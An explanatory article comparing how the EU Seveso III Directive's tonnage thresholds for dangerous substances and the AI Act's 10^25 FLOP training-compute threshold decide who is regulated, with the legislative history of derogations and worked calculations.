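# Exceptions to quantity thresholds in the Seveso III Directive and the EU AI Act

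## How tonnes and training compute decide who is regulated

The Seveso III Directive and the AI Act are European Union laws that use a measured quantity to decide who has the heaviest safety duties. The directive applies to industrial sites that hold dangerous chemicals and uses the amount in tonnes. The AI Act applies to a wide range of AI products. For the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar tools, it uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Legislators wanted to prevent explosions and toxic releases from chemicals and large-scale harm from very capable AI, and they chose quantities that a company can calculate before any harm occurs.

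Tonnes and training compute are sometimes misleading measures of risk. A warehouse may hold hundreds of tonnes of a substance that could hardly escape in a harmful form, and a developer may use an enormous amount of compute to train a mediocre model. Both laws allow exceptions, but the disputes over them are hard to understand without knowing the ordinary rule.

### Annex I of the Seveso III Directive

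Seveso is an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The law now in force, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is the third named after the town and replaced the Seveso II Directive of 1996. It covered 11,059 establishments in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). An establishment is the whole area under one operator's control, not a single tank or building. Power companies, fuel depots, wholesalers and retailers account for about a third of the establishments covered.

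Annex I determines which sites the Seveso III Directive covers. Part 1 lists hazard categories, covering health hazards such as acute toxicity, physical hazards such as flammability, hazards to the aquatic environment, and a few others. Part 2 lists particular substances in 48 entries. Any substance or mixture covered by either part is a "dangerous substance". Most entries have two qualifying quantities. A site that reaches the smaller quantity is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the larger is an upper-tier establishment. If a substance listed in Part 2 also falls in a hazard category, the quantities in its own entry apply.

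| Annex I entry | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxic, category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Flammable liquids, ordinary conditions | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Aquatic environment, acute 1 or chronic 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Aquatic environment, chronic 2 | 200 | 500 |
| Chlorine (named) | 10 | 25 |
| Phosgene (named) | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Petroleum products and alternative fuels (named) | 2,500 | 25,000 |

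The thresholds vary widely because a tonne of phosgene is far more dangerous to people nearby than a tonne of petrol. The upper-tier threshold for dioxins is one kilogram.

The notes to the annex require operators to count the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so a site that averages 80 tonnes but peaks at 150 counts as holding 150. A summation rule applies to sites where no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its qualifying quantity and adds the fractions, and the directive covers the site if the total reaches 1. For example, 60 tonnes of one substance and 50 tonnes of another, each with a qualifying quantity of 100 tonnes, give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site is covered. The operator does this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards.

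Part 1 takes its definitions of "acute toxic" and "flammable liquid" from the CLP Regulation, the EU's general law on classifying, labelling and packaging chemicals. Once a substance's CLP classification matches a category in Part 1, every site with enough of it automatically falls under the directive, without a separate decision about accidents.

Before the directive existed, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) predicted that new test data would keep changing CLP classifications, and warned that substances could end up "inappropriately included or excluded" whether or not they present a major-accident hazard. A CLP classification records a hazard, which the directive defines as an intrinsic property with the potential to do damage. A major accident is a major emission, fire or explosion at a covered establishment that seriously endangers health or the environment. For that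 to happen, the substance has to escape in a harmful form, and its classification may reveal little about how likely that is.

Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, notify the authorities of what they hold, and write and carry out a major-accident prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also submit a safety report with an analysis of possible accident scenarios, draw up an internal emergency plan, and give the authorities the information they need to prepare an external one. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years.

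Suppose a depot stores 150 tonnes of a substance that is very toxic to aquatic life and nothing else the directive covers. It is a lower-tier establishment, because the qualifying quantities are 100 tonnes for the lower tier and 200 for the upper. Another 50 tonnes would make it upper-tier, since a site that exactly equals the threshold has reached it. If the substance had previously been in the milder chronic 2 category, where duties begin at 200 tonnes, the reclassification would have brought the depot under the directive even though the amount stored had not changed.

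### The chain in Article 51 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The classification rule is short. In the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text as of 27 July 2026, it runs like this:

training compute above 10^25 FLOP → presumed high-impact capabilities → classification as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk

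FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to such capabilities, for instance to public health or security. The Act's preamble goes straight from the threshold to systemic risk. It says that a model that meets the threshold "should be presumed" to have systemic risk (*Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The operative article treats high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as separate steps, so a provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) has two different points to argue.

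Classification adds duties to the documentation and copyright rules that providers of general-purpose models already face. *Article 55*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. For a year the Commission could not enforce any of these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

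*Recital 111* of the AI Act describes training compute, counted in operations, as only one of the "relevant approximations" for what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy" but defend it as a single number, fairly easy to estimate, that reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. Developers have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will.

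For many language models the estimate takes one multiplication. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text that it learns from. In a large dense transformer, the common design in which every parameter helps to process every token, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model, and about four to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to

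6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is a fifth above the threshold. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation. With the values that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of that in practice), 10,000 chips would finish this training run in about four weeks.

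The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 1.2 × 10^25 may have used anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, and the bottom of that range is below the threshold. The total includes fine-tuning after the main training run and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples that the developer throws away. If our provider had stopped at 8 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and another 5 × 10^23 of fine-tuning would put the model over it.

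Compute used for safety testing and failed experiments does not count toward a model's training compute. In distillation, where a larger "parent" model's outputs teach a smaller one, the compute that went into the parent does not count either. This exclusion looks significant because distillation can make a small model good with little compute.

### A fixed scope rule and a rebuttable presumption

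Formally, Seveso has a fixed scope rule and the AI Act has a rebuttable presumption. Under Seveso's rule, the quantity and classification of a substance decide whether a site is covered. The operator of the 150-tonne depot can dispute these facts by showing that its stock never exceeds 90 tonnes or that the substance belongs in a different CLP category. It cannot avoid regulation by showing that the substance could never cause a major accident, because the rule contains no such condition. The Commission considers that argument under Article 4, which has it assess whether a substance can in practice cause a major accident. It may then propose legislation to exclude the substance for every site in the EU.

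A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that is drawn from one fact and stands until the affected party disproves it. The provider in the AI example can accept the figure of 1.2 × 10^25 operations and still argue, under Article 52(2), that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, that model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, but the threshold stays the same for all other models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk by an individual decision.

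The formal difference between a rebuttable presumption and a fixed rule matters little to a company if nobody manages to rebut the presumption.

The laws also differ in who can change the thresholds. The Seveso III Directive lets the Commission update Annexes II to VI by delegated act, which is a rule the Commission adopts under powers given by an existing law. That power does not cover Annex I, which sets the qualifying quantities, so changing them requires new legislation. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

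### Two kinds of error, and who has to prove them

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers a case that lacks the danger it is meant to address, and under-inclusive when it misses a case that has that danger. If the depot's substance comes in a form that could not reach water in any plausible accident, the directive is over-inclusive in covering it. The AI Act's compute threshold would be under-inclusive for a distilled model that needed only 5 × 10^24 FLOP but performs like the best models on the market. Moving a threshold reduces one error but increases the other, which is why there are exceptions as well as a number.

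As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without any change to the law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Even a threshold ten times higher would not stay selective for long. Epoch AI, which tracks the compute behind notable models, dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The July text still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

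By the Act's own definition, many of those extra models probably should not be covered, because high-impact capabilities are relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines expressly reject a fixed level. So a model that trails the leaders by a wide margin has a fair claim not to be regulated. But if a certain level of capability was dangerous in 2024, it is hard to see why it should be safe in 2027 merely because other models have improved, except to the extent that defences have improved too. Some of the extra models may therefore still warrant regulation. People who disagree about whether the threshold is too low may be disagreeing about whether to judge capability against other models or against a fixed level.

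The party with the burden of proof must produce the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive, while the standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. The European Commission places the burden on providers who seek to rebut the AI Act's presumption, and asks them for substantiated arguments "manifestly calling into question" it. The Commission bases its enforcement on this reading of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

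Suppose the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations scores slightly below the leading models on some benchmarks and level with them on others. These mixed results might leave the model unclassified if the Commission had to prove high-impact capabilities, but it stays classified because the burden of proof is on the provider. Stronger evidence from the provider might show that the model more likely than not falls short of the frontier, yet still not "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

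Seveso also places a burden of proof on operators, but it concerns compliance by sites already in scope. Under Article 5, the operator must be able to prove to inspectors, at any time, that it has taken all necessary measures against accidents. The European Parliament and Council set a much stricter test for taking a substance out of scope. It must be "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release that could create a major accident, and a member state that asks for the assessment must supply the supporting justification.

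## The Seveso II dispensation and the 2010 plan to widen it

Under Seveso II, an operator who believed that a dangerous substance could not cause a major accident could only ask to write a shorter safety report. In 2010 the Commission proposed much stronger remedies, including a power to remove substances from the directive without new legislation. Parliament and the Council dropped almost all of them before adopting Seveso III.

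### Article 9(6) of Seveso II

The European Union's Seveso II Directive, formally *Council Directive 96/82/EC of 9 December 1996* (1996), already had two tiers of qualifying quantities. Article 9 required operators of sites that reached the higher tier to write a safety report, and Article 9(6) allowed a dispensation from part of that report. The article did not specify who could request the dispensation, but the operator had the reason to do so because it had to write the report.

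The operator had to satisfy the competent authority (the national or regional regulator) that particular substances on the site were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard". The authority judged this against the Commission's EU-wide criteria. If the operator succeeded, the member state could limit the safety report to information relevant to the remaining hazards, but the word "may" in the article meant it did not have to.

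According to the preamble of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 June 1998 on harmonised criteria for dispensations* (1998), the criteria had no effect on the qualifying quantities, so a substance covered by a dispensation still counted towards the thresholds. For example, a warehouse with 250 tonnes of a solid that was very toxic to aquatic life would have been over the upper-tier threshold of 200 tonnes. With a dispensation, the operator could leave most of the information otherwise required on that solid out of its safety report, but the warehouse remained an upper-tier establishment, with emergency plans and inspections. The 150-tonne depot from the previous section would have gained nothing, because lower-tier sites did not have to write a safety report.

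### The four criteria in Decision 98/433/EC

A substance had to meet at least one of these:

1. Physical form: the substance is a solid, and it cannot release matter or energy in a way that could create a major-accident hazard, either in normal conditions or in abnormal ones that people can reasonably foresee.
2. Containment and quantities: the packaging and the amounts are such that even the largest release possible "under any circumstances" cannot create a major-accident hazard.
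3. Location and quantities: the amounts are small enough, and far enough from other dangerous substances, that they can neither create a major-accident hazard themselves nor set off an accident involving the others.
4. Classification: the substance is in scope only because of its general hazard category, it cannot create a major-accident hazard, and the category is therefore inappropriate for this purpose.

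The containment criterion looks harder to meet than the one for solids, because it is not limited to reasonably foreseeable events. An operator with thousands of small bottles could easily show that one broken bottle would do little harm, but it would also have to account for a fire that engulfed the whole warehouse.

The classification criterion was close to circular. Under it, the authority was to grant relief if the substance could not create a major-accident hazard, which is what the operator was trying to show, and the criterion included no test for deciding this. It also did not apply to substances that Seveso II listed by name, such as chlorine, because those were not in scope through a general category.

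Seveso II allowed relief at a single site on the grounds of a substance's physical form, classification, containment or location. The first two are mostly facts about the substance and would be much the same at any site in Europe, while the other two depend on how a particular operator stores it. The Commission based its 2010 plan on separating these two kinds of grounds.

### "Little used"

In its 2010 impact assessment, the European Commission called the dispensation "little used" but attached no figure to the remark. The same document does show how many sites could have asked for one. In November 2009 the directive covered 9,725 establishments, of which 4,496 were upper-tier: 1,071 in Germany, 553 in France, 519 in Italy, 411 in the United Kingdom and the rest spread over the other member states. So more than half of all sites were ineligible from the start. How many of the remainder applied,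 and how many authorities refused, is unclear. The Commission did propose to monitor the number of derogations in future, with the reasons for each. (A derogation is EU jargon for permission to depart from a rule.)

The Commission's main complaint was that the dispensation, besides being little used, was the wrong tool for a substance that posed no major-accident hazard anywhere. Such a substance, it thought, should not be in the directive at all. The directive also had no equivalent tool for a dangerous substance that its categories missed. Any change to Annex I needed a new law from Parliament and the Council, which was slow.

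The switch to CLP classifications made this urgent. The old hazard categories would disappear on 1 June 2015, and the new toxicity categories had different boundaries. The Commission estimated that its preferred alignment would bring 221 sites into scope and take 405 out.

### The five options and their costs

The Commission compared five ways of adapting Annex I after the switch.

| Option | Who would decide | Effect | Estimated cost |
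|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Do nothing | Parliament and Council, for any change to Annex I | Operators keep only the shorter safety report | €8 million a year for industry and €800,000 for authorities, if the number of sites rises by 5% |
| (b) Widen the existing dispensation | Member states, site by site | Upper-tier sites may also avoid duties such as emergency plans and public information | No figure |
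| (c) EU-wide derogation for a substance | Commission, by delegated act | Lighter duties or full exemption at every site | €300,000 a year to handle requests |
| (d) General derogation for a site | Member states, site by site | Lighter duties or full exemption at that site | No figure |
| (e) Safeguard clause | Commission, by delegated act | A dangerous substance that the categories missed comes into scope | Depends on use |

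Option (c) would have developed the criteria on physical form and classification, and option (d) those on containment and location.

The €8 million is a scenario, not a forecast. The Commission assumed that 20 harmless substances would enter the directive and raise the number of sites in each tier by 5%. It put administrative costs at €30,000 a year for an upper-tier site and €5,000 for a lower-tier one. With the site counts from November 2009, the sum is

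5% × 4,496 × €30,000 + 5% × 5,227 × €5,000 ≈ €8.05 million

This figure counts every affected site as new to the directive, although the Commission acknowledged that many would probably have been covered already because of something else they stored. On the other hand, the figure leaves out physical changes to sites, such as better containment, which the Commission could not estimate.

The €8 million saving from EU-wide derogations is about 27 times the €300,000 annual handling cost, but it depends on the Commission granting relief for all 20 substances. It is fairer to judge option (c) by how many sites it would have to spare to cover that cost. At €30,000 each, keeping ten upper-tier sites out of the directive would be enough. If the sites were already in scope, it would take about 20, because the Commission assumed that an operator who has already paid for its safety report and emergency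 plans saves only half as much by leaving. A derogation for one widely stored substance could plausibly spare either number of sites.

The Commission was more worried about derogations for individual sites, because national authorities might apply the criteria differently and exempt one warehouse but not a competitor across the border. It still preferred a package that combined both kinds of derogation with the safeguard clause. It decided against special entries for flammable aerosols and for sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, and noted that the new derogations might deal with them later. During the consultation, national authorities disagreed about whether wider derogations were needed and whether the Commission should be able to amend Annex I by delegated act.

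### What the safeguard clause was for

The other options dealt with over-inclusion, while the safeguard clause was for substances that presented a major-accident hazard but fell outside Annex I. The switch to CLP was likely to create some. Under the old rules, a substance was "very toxic" if its lethal dose was below 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and duties began at 5 tonnes. The most toxic CLP category only covers lethal doses up to 5 milligrams. A substance with a lethal dose of 10 milligrams would therefore fall into the next category, where duties begin at 50 tonnes. Reclassification alone would move a site with 20 tonnes of it from upper-tier to unregulated.

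The Commission estimated that this realignment alone would remove 314 sites from the Directive's scope. It saw the safeguard clause as a way to bring back any that should have stayed in, and to cover hazardous nanomaterials. In principle, the clause could also have covered a substance with no hazard classification, such as carbon dioxide.

Under the 2010 proposal, a member state that considered an unlisted substance a major-accident hazard could take "appropriate measures" straight away and notify the Commission. The Commission could then add the substance to Annex I by delegated act, which would extend the directive's duties to sites across the EU.

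### How Article 4 changed between 2010 and 2012

The European Commission put this package into Article 4 of its proposal for the new directive, COM(2010) 781. Very little of it survived.

| | Commission proposal, December 2010 | Parliament's committee, October 2011 | Adopted directive, July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for a substance across the EU | Commission removes it from scope by delegated act | Commission grants a conditional derogation by delegated act | Commission assesses it, but only new legislation can exclude it |
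| Relief for a single site | Member state may lift Articles 7 to 19 | Member state may lift upper-tier duties only | None in Article 4 |
| Criteria | Commission writes them later, by delegated act | The four criteria of 1998, in an annex | A test in Article 4 itself |
| A dangerous substance that Annex I misses | Member state acts, and the Commission may add it by delegated act | Member state acts, but only new legislation can add it | Only new legislation can add it |

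The 2010 proposal would have allowed single sites to be exempted from Articles 7 to 19, which covered the accident prevention policy, the safety report, emergency plans, land-use planning and inspections. An exempt operator would have kept few duties beyond the general duty to prevent major accidents and the duty to notify the authorities of its substances. The member state would have had to send the Commission a list of exempt sites and its reasons for exempting them.

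The Commission also asked for these powers before it had written the criteria for using them, and the proposal's Annex VII, which was meant to contain the criteria, was empty. In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781*, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission promised to base the criteria on Decision 98/433/EC and adopt them by 30 June 2013. That would have left almost two years to decide on derogations before the CLP rules became definitive.

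Parliament's environment committee took this up first. In its report for the European Parliament (2011), by the Hungarian member János Áder, the committee called the Article 4 derogation mechanism "positive" and wanted assessments to start quickly whenever a substance's classification changed. But it objected to how much the Commission would decide alone. The criteria determined how far the derogations reached, so the committee regarded them as an essential part of the law, and the EU treaties allow delegated acts only for non-essential parts. The committee called an empty annex "not acceptable", inserted the four criteria from 1998, and invited the Commission to propose better ones while the law was still under negotiation.

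The committee narrowed both kinds of relief. A substance would qualify only under specific conditions, which the Commission would have to list with it, and would formally remain within the directive's scope. A single site could be excused from upper-tier duties, such as the safety report and emergency plans, but would still have to meet at least the lower-tier ones, because the committee did not want the level of protection to fall. This was close to option (b), which the Commission had not chosen.

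In the safeguard clause, the committee kept the right of member states to act but removed the Commission's power to add substances. It reasoned that a new entry in Annex I could bring many sites under the directive at high cost, so Parliament and the Council should decide. Member states could protect themselves in the meantime. This position was not entirely consistent with another of the committee's amendments, which would have let the Commission lower qualifying quantities by delegated act after a national warning. A much lower quantity can bring in as many sites as a new entry.

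In October 2011, Parliament's committee still wanted EU-wide derogations by delegated act and a reduced safeguard clause. The text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2012, by 593 votes to 12 with 6 abstentions, included neither. The amendments were a compromise with the Council, according to the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2012).

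It is harder to establish who insisted on the deletions. The governments in the Council had doubts of their own. The European Parliament summarised two progress reports. The first listed derogations, "in particular for individual establishments", among the points that ministers still had to discuss. The second described intensive talks with Parliament and key elements still open. Since the committee had voted to keep the delegated acts for derogations, the most likely explanation is that the Council wanted them removed. This is an inference from the order of the texts, and the governments' reasons remain unclear. They could have used the committee's own argument that changes to scope are too important for delegated acts.

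The new directive required the Commission to assess substances rather than empowering it to exclude them. The European Parliament and Council took the test from the 1998 criterion for solids, which referred to a release "of matter or energy" in normal and abnormal conditions, and extended it to any dangerous substance. The four criteria lapsed with Seveso II on 31 May 2015.

Losing the safeguard clause probably mattered less for individual countries than for the EU as a whole. The treaties let a member state adopt stricter environmental protection than a directive of this kind requires, so a government worried about a substance outside Annex I can still regulate it at home. But the EU lost the quick way to extend such a rule to the other member states.

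## Article 4 of Seveso III: assessing whether a substance can cause a major accident

Under Article 4, the Commission assesses whether a substance can cause a major accident. The article is what remained of the 2010 package. Companies have no formal role in the assessment.

### Who can start an assessment

The Commission can open an assessment itself "where appropriate", and it must carry one out when a member state notifies it of a substance. A government that considers a substance free of major-accident hazard "shall" notify the Commission and send its justification. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce this duty, because it depends on what the government thinks, and a government that has never studied the substance has no view to report.

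Operators have no right to apply to the Commission themselves. An upper-tier operator could once ask its own regulator for a dispensation, but now has to persuade its government to put the case to the Commission. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and provides no appeal if the government declines to notify. Article 4 is still an improvement in principle for lower-tier sites like the 150-tonne depot, since the dispensation did not benefit them.

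Any dangerous substance is eligible for assessment under Article 4, whether a hazard category covers it or Annex I lists it by name. A government could in theory notify the Commission about chlorine, although chlorine would certainly fail the assessment.

### "Impossible in practice"

The Commission must decide whether it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a release of matter or energy that could create a major accident. The assessment covers both normal and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. A release of energy means a fire or an explosion, so a substance that never leaves the site can still fail the test if it burns or detonates.

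The claim that a substance cannot cause a major accident applies to every site in the EU, so one credible counterexample defeats it. Showing that accidents are rare is not enough. If an accident is expected once in 10,000 years at any one site, and 1,000 sites hold the substance, the EU should expect one every ten years. AMEC's *Methods for assessing environmental consequences* (2014), part of a consultants' study for the Commission, concludes that accident frequency is unlikely to be an appropriate factor under Article 4. In ordinary safety work, by contrast, several countries accept a severe accident scenario if it is improbable enough.

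Likelihood still matters at one point, because deciding which abnormal conditions people can "reasonably" foresee is partly a judgement about how probable they are. Article 4 gives no cut-off for that probability. An assessor can presumably ignore a meteorite, but it is less clear whether a flood or an act of sabotage counts. Fire clearly counts, because the article gives it as an example of an accident for which the notifying government must describe the conditions.

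### The evidence

The Commission must base its assessment on at least one of these characteristics:

- the physical form of the substance, during normal handling or after an unplanned loss of containment;
- its inherent properties, especially those that govern how it spreads in an accident, such as molecular mass and saturated vapour pressure (a measure of how readily it evaporates);
- for mixtures, the maximum concentration of the substances in them.

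Under Article 4, the listed characteristics are only the kinds of evidence that count, and the substance must still pass the test. A low vapour pressure, for example, shows that a substance will not form a toxic cloud, but not that it will not get into a river. Under the 1998 criteria, meeting any one of the four was enough to qualify for the dispensation.

The list leaves out quantity and location, which appeared in two of the 1998 criteria. They had to be dropped because an exclusion applies to any amount of the substance anywhere in the EU. An exclusion sought by an operator with 150 tonnes on a remote industrial estate would also cover another operator's 5,000 tonnes beside a drinking-water reservoir.

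The Commission should take "containment and generic packing" into account where appropriate, particularly where specific EU legislation covers them. "Generic" suggests the packaging that the substance comes in everywhere, rather than one company's reinforced store. But the Commission may also have to consider the form of the substance after containment has failed, so it can hardly assume that every package will hold. The most sensible reading is probably that standard packaging can limit how much escapes at once.

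Annex I already gives credit for the packaging of explosives. The Seveso Expert Group, in which national representatives discuss the directive with the Commission, explains how this works for fireworks and similar articles in *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018). An article's classification determines the Seveso category of its explosive contents, but only while the article stays in the packaging in which it obtained that classification. If someone removes or changes the packaging, the operator has to re-evaluate the classification.

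A notifying government also needs a large information file. It has to include the following:

| Type of information | Examples in Article 4 |
|---|---|
| Physical and chemical properties | Boiling point, viscosity, solubility, reactivity |
| Health and physical hazards | Toxicity, flammability, how the substance attacks the body, ratio of injuries to deaths |
| Environmental hazards | Toxicity to wildlife, persistence, build-up in organisms, long-range transport |
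| EU classification | Where available |
| Operating conditions | Temperature and pressure in storage, in use, and in foreseeable accidents such as a fire |

The government needs all of this even if the substance is in scope for only one hazard. For example, it must find a ratio of injuries to deaths for a substance covered only because it is toxic to fish, even though that ratio concerns harm to people. The file also contains much more than a company needs to classify a substance, since classification does not depend on how the substance behaves in a warehouse fire.

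### From assessment to exclusion

If a substance passes the Article 4 assessment, the Commission can propose legislation to exempt it but cannot grant the exemption itself. Parliament and the Council may amend or reject the proposal. The Commission has to make a proposal only "if appropriate", so it could agree that a substance cannot cause a major accident and still decide that a single substance does not justify reopening the directive.

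The misreading is understandable, because the term "derogation" stayed in use after the plan for one was dropped. EU Monitor's *Seveso expert group*, a register entry on the group's work, records a meeting on 1 February 2013 about the "derogation methodology" that the Commission intended to develop under Article 4. The article had been adopted seven months earlier without a derogation.

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 25 covers Annexes II to VI but not Annex I, so the Commission cannot use it here. Annexes II to VI deal with matters such as the contents of safety reports and the criteria for reporting an accident. The Commission reported in 2021 that it had not used this power in the previous five years, because it saw no evident technical progress that called for it.

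If an exclusion did become law, every site could stop counting the substance, although many sites would remain in the directive because of other things they store. Consider a warehouse with 150 tonnes of the excluded substance and 120 tonnes of another, both very toxic to aquatic life, with qualifying quantities of 100 and 200 tonnes. Before the exclusion, its upper-tier sum is

(150 + 120) / 200 = 1.35

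so it is an upper-tier establishment. Afterwards, only the 120 tonnes count. That gives 0.6 for the upper tier and 1.2 for the lower, and the warehouse drops to the lower tier. It no longer needs a safety report, but it still needs an accident prevention policy. The 150-tonne depot, which holds nothing else that the directive covers, would leave it altogether, unless its own government chose to keep regulating the substance under national law.

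### The 2014 study of methods

Article 4 sets a test but gives no method for applying it, so the Commission hired outside experts to develop one. AMEC, an engineering consultancy, did the work with INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, and EU-VRi, a European risk-management institute. They finished in December 2014, half a year before the CLP-based hazard categories took effect.

The consultants divided the work into tasks. Task 1 included substances with several hazards, Task 2 covered models of harm to people, and Task 3 covered harm to the environment. Task 4 covered accident scenarios and the overall assessment, and Task 6 covered the criteria for calling an accident major. The environmental methods in Task 3 matter most for the kind of substance discussed so far, and AMEC acknowledged that they are less developed than the methods for human health.

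The order of work is simple:

1. List the major-accident scenarios that could involve the substance.
2. Rule out any that its physical and chemical properties make impossible.
3. Model the consequences of the rest, if a model would add anything.
4. Compare the results with the criteria for a major accident.

Screening scenarios before modelling saves effort, because an assessor who can show that a substance has no way to reach people or water does not need to calculate how far it would spread. AMEC gives the example of a substance that sites use only as a liquid and that would solidify at ordinary temperatures if it leaked. AMEC suggests that a reasoned argument from the substance's properties could then be the main part of the demonstration.

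For substances that remain after screening, the study requires the assessor to assume the worst conditions found anywhere in the EU, because an exclusion applies everywhere. The assessor must assume the most sensitive river or wetland and the largest plausible release, and must not rely on protection at a particular site, such as a basin that catches spills.

AMEC examined six environmental methods in detail and found difficulties with all of them under these conditions.

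| Method | How it works | Difficulty under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Czech hazard and vulnerability index; Swedish environment-accident index | Scores the substance, the amount and the surroundings | With worst-case surroundings and amounts, a score cannot show that a major accident is impossible |
| British and Spanish risk assessments | Trace a release from its source to the wildlife or water it could harm, and weigh its likelihood | Likelihood does not belong in the test, and such assessments are usually specific to one site |
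| Dispersion modelling, as in work by Kontić and Gerbec | Builds accident scenarios and estimates how far a spill spreads in water | Needs many runs to represent Europe's range of rivers and lakes |
| Proteus, a Dutch computer model | Follows a spill through drains and basins into surface water | The assessor has to bypass the basins, ignore the probabilities, and run many cases |

Scores from the index methods depend heavily on how much of a substance escapes and where it goes, so once an assessor sets both to the worst value, even a fairly benign substance can appear to need further analysis. AMEC thought the indexes might still help with early screening, by comparing a candidate with substances whose accident potential is already known.

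AMEC did not recommend a single method and left the choice to expert judgement. It described its material as non-prescriptive, so an assessor may use a method the material does not cover. It also warned that reliably showing that a substance cannot cause a major accident would probably take a great deal of repeated modelling, perhaps more than is justified.

That warning may understate the problem. An assessor can show that a major accident is possible with a single model run, but cannot quite rule one out with any number of runs, because someone can always propose a smaller river or a bigger spill. A substance that needs detailed modelling is therefore already hard to exclude, and the realistic candidates are those that an assessor can clear at the screening stage from their properties alone.

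Ineris's *Benchmark européen de quelques méthodes permettant de considérer les conséquences environnementales* (2026), a 96-page report for the French authorities, continues the comparison of methods by reviewing several European approaches.

### A dense solid that is toxic to aquatic life

The depot's 150 tonnes can serve as a test case if we invent some properties for the substance. In this example, it comes as pellets four times as dense as water and, like lead, has a negligible vapour pressure. It does not burn or explode and is harmless to people. Its LC50, the concentration that kills half of the fish in a standard test, is 0.5 milligrams per litre, and water can dissolve up to 20 milligrams per litre of it.

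Much of the case for exclusion is strong. The substance cannot form a toxic cloud, and it has no energy to release. If a forklift truck tears open a pallet of bags, the pellets stay on the floor and can be swept up. If a lorry tips a load into a river, the pellets sink and are slow to dissolve because they have little surface area for their weight. Article 4 accepts both physical form and vapour pressure as evidence.

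The case is weaker if the warehouse burns. The substance is not flammable, but the pallets and plastic bags are, and other sites may store it next to solvents. Firefighters pour on water, which runs over the pellets and down the drains. A well-known accident of this kind happened in 1986, when water from a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel carried pesticides into the Rhine. The Proteus model measures severity against that accident.

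A rough calculation shows how little of the substance would have to escape. Assume that the fire brigade uses 5,000 cubic metres of water over four hours, and that the water dissolves as much of the substance as it can hold. A concentration of 20 milligrams per litre is the same as 20 grams per cubic metre, so the water carries away

5,000 m³ × 20 g/m³ = 100 kg

That is less than a thousandth of the depot's stock. Now let it drain into a small river with a flow of 10 cubic metres a second. In four hours, 144,000 cubic metres of river water pass the drain, and the concentration is about

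100,000 g / 144,000 m³ ≈ 0.7 g/m³ = 0.7 mg per litre

which is above the LC50. In a river ten times larger it would be 0.07 milligrams per litre, about a seventh of the LC50. An operator on the larger river could make a respectable argument that its own site is safe, but Article 4 has no use for it, because some other site in the EU is on the smaller one.

A government could defend the notification on several grounds. Pellets dissolve slowly, so the firewater might pick up far less than 100 kilograms. Standard fish tests last about four days, whereas the contaminated water would pass any point on the river within hours. Even if fish died, the accident might not count as major, because the British method that AMEC reviewed excludes harm to surface water if the water recovers within a year.

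These replies help, but each leaves a gap. If the firewater drained into a lake holding 200,000 cubic metres, the same 100 kilograms would raise the concentration to the LC50, and the substance would not flow away after four hours. Some countries use a stricter concentration than the LC50. The one-year rule comes from Britain, and Article 4 does not adopt it. AMEC suggested starting from the Annex VI criteria for reporting accidents to the Commission, but noted that these do not define a major accident either.

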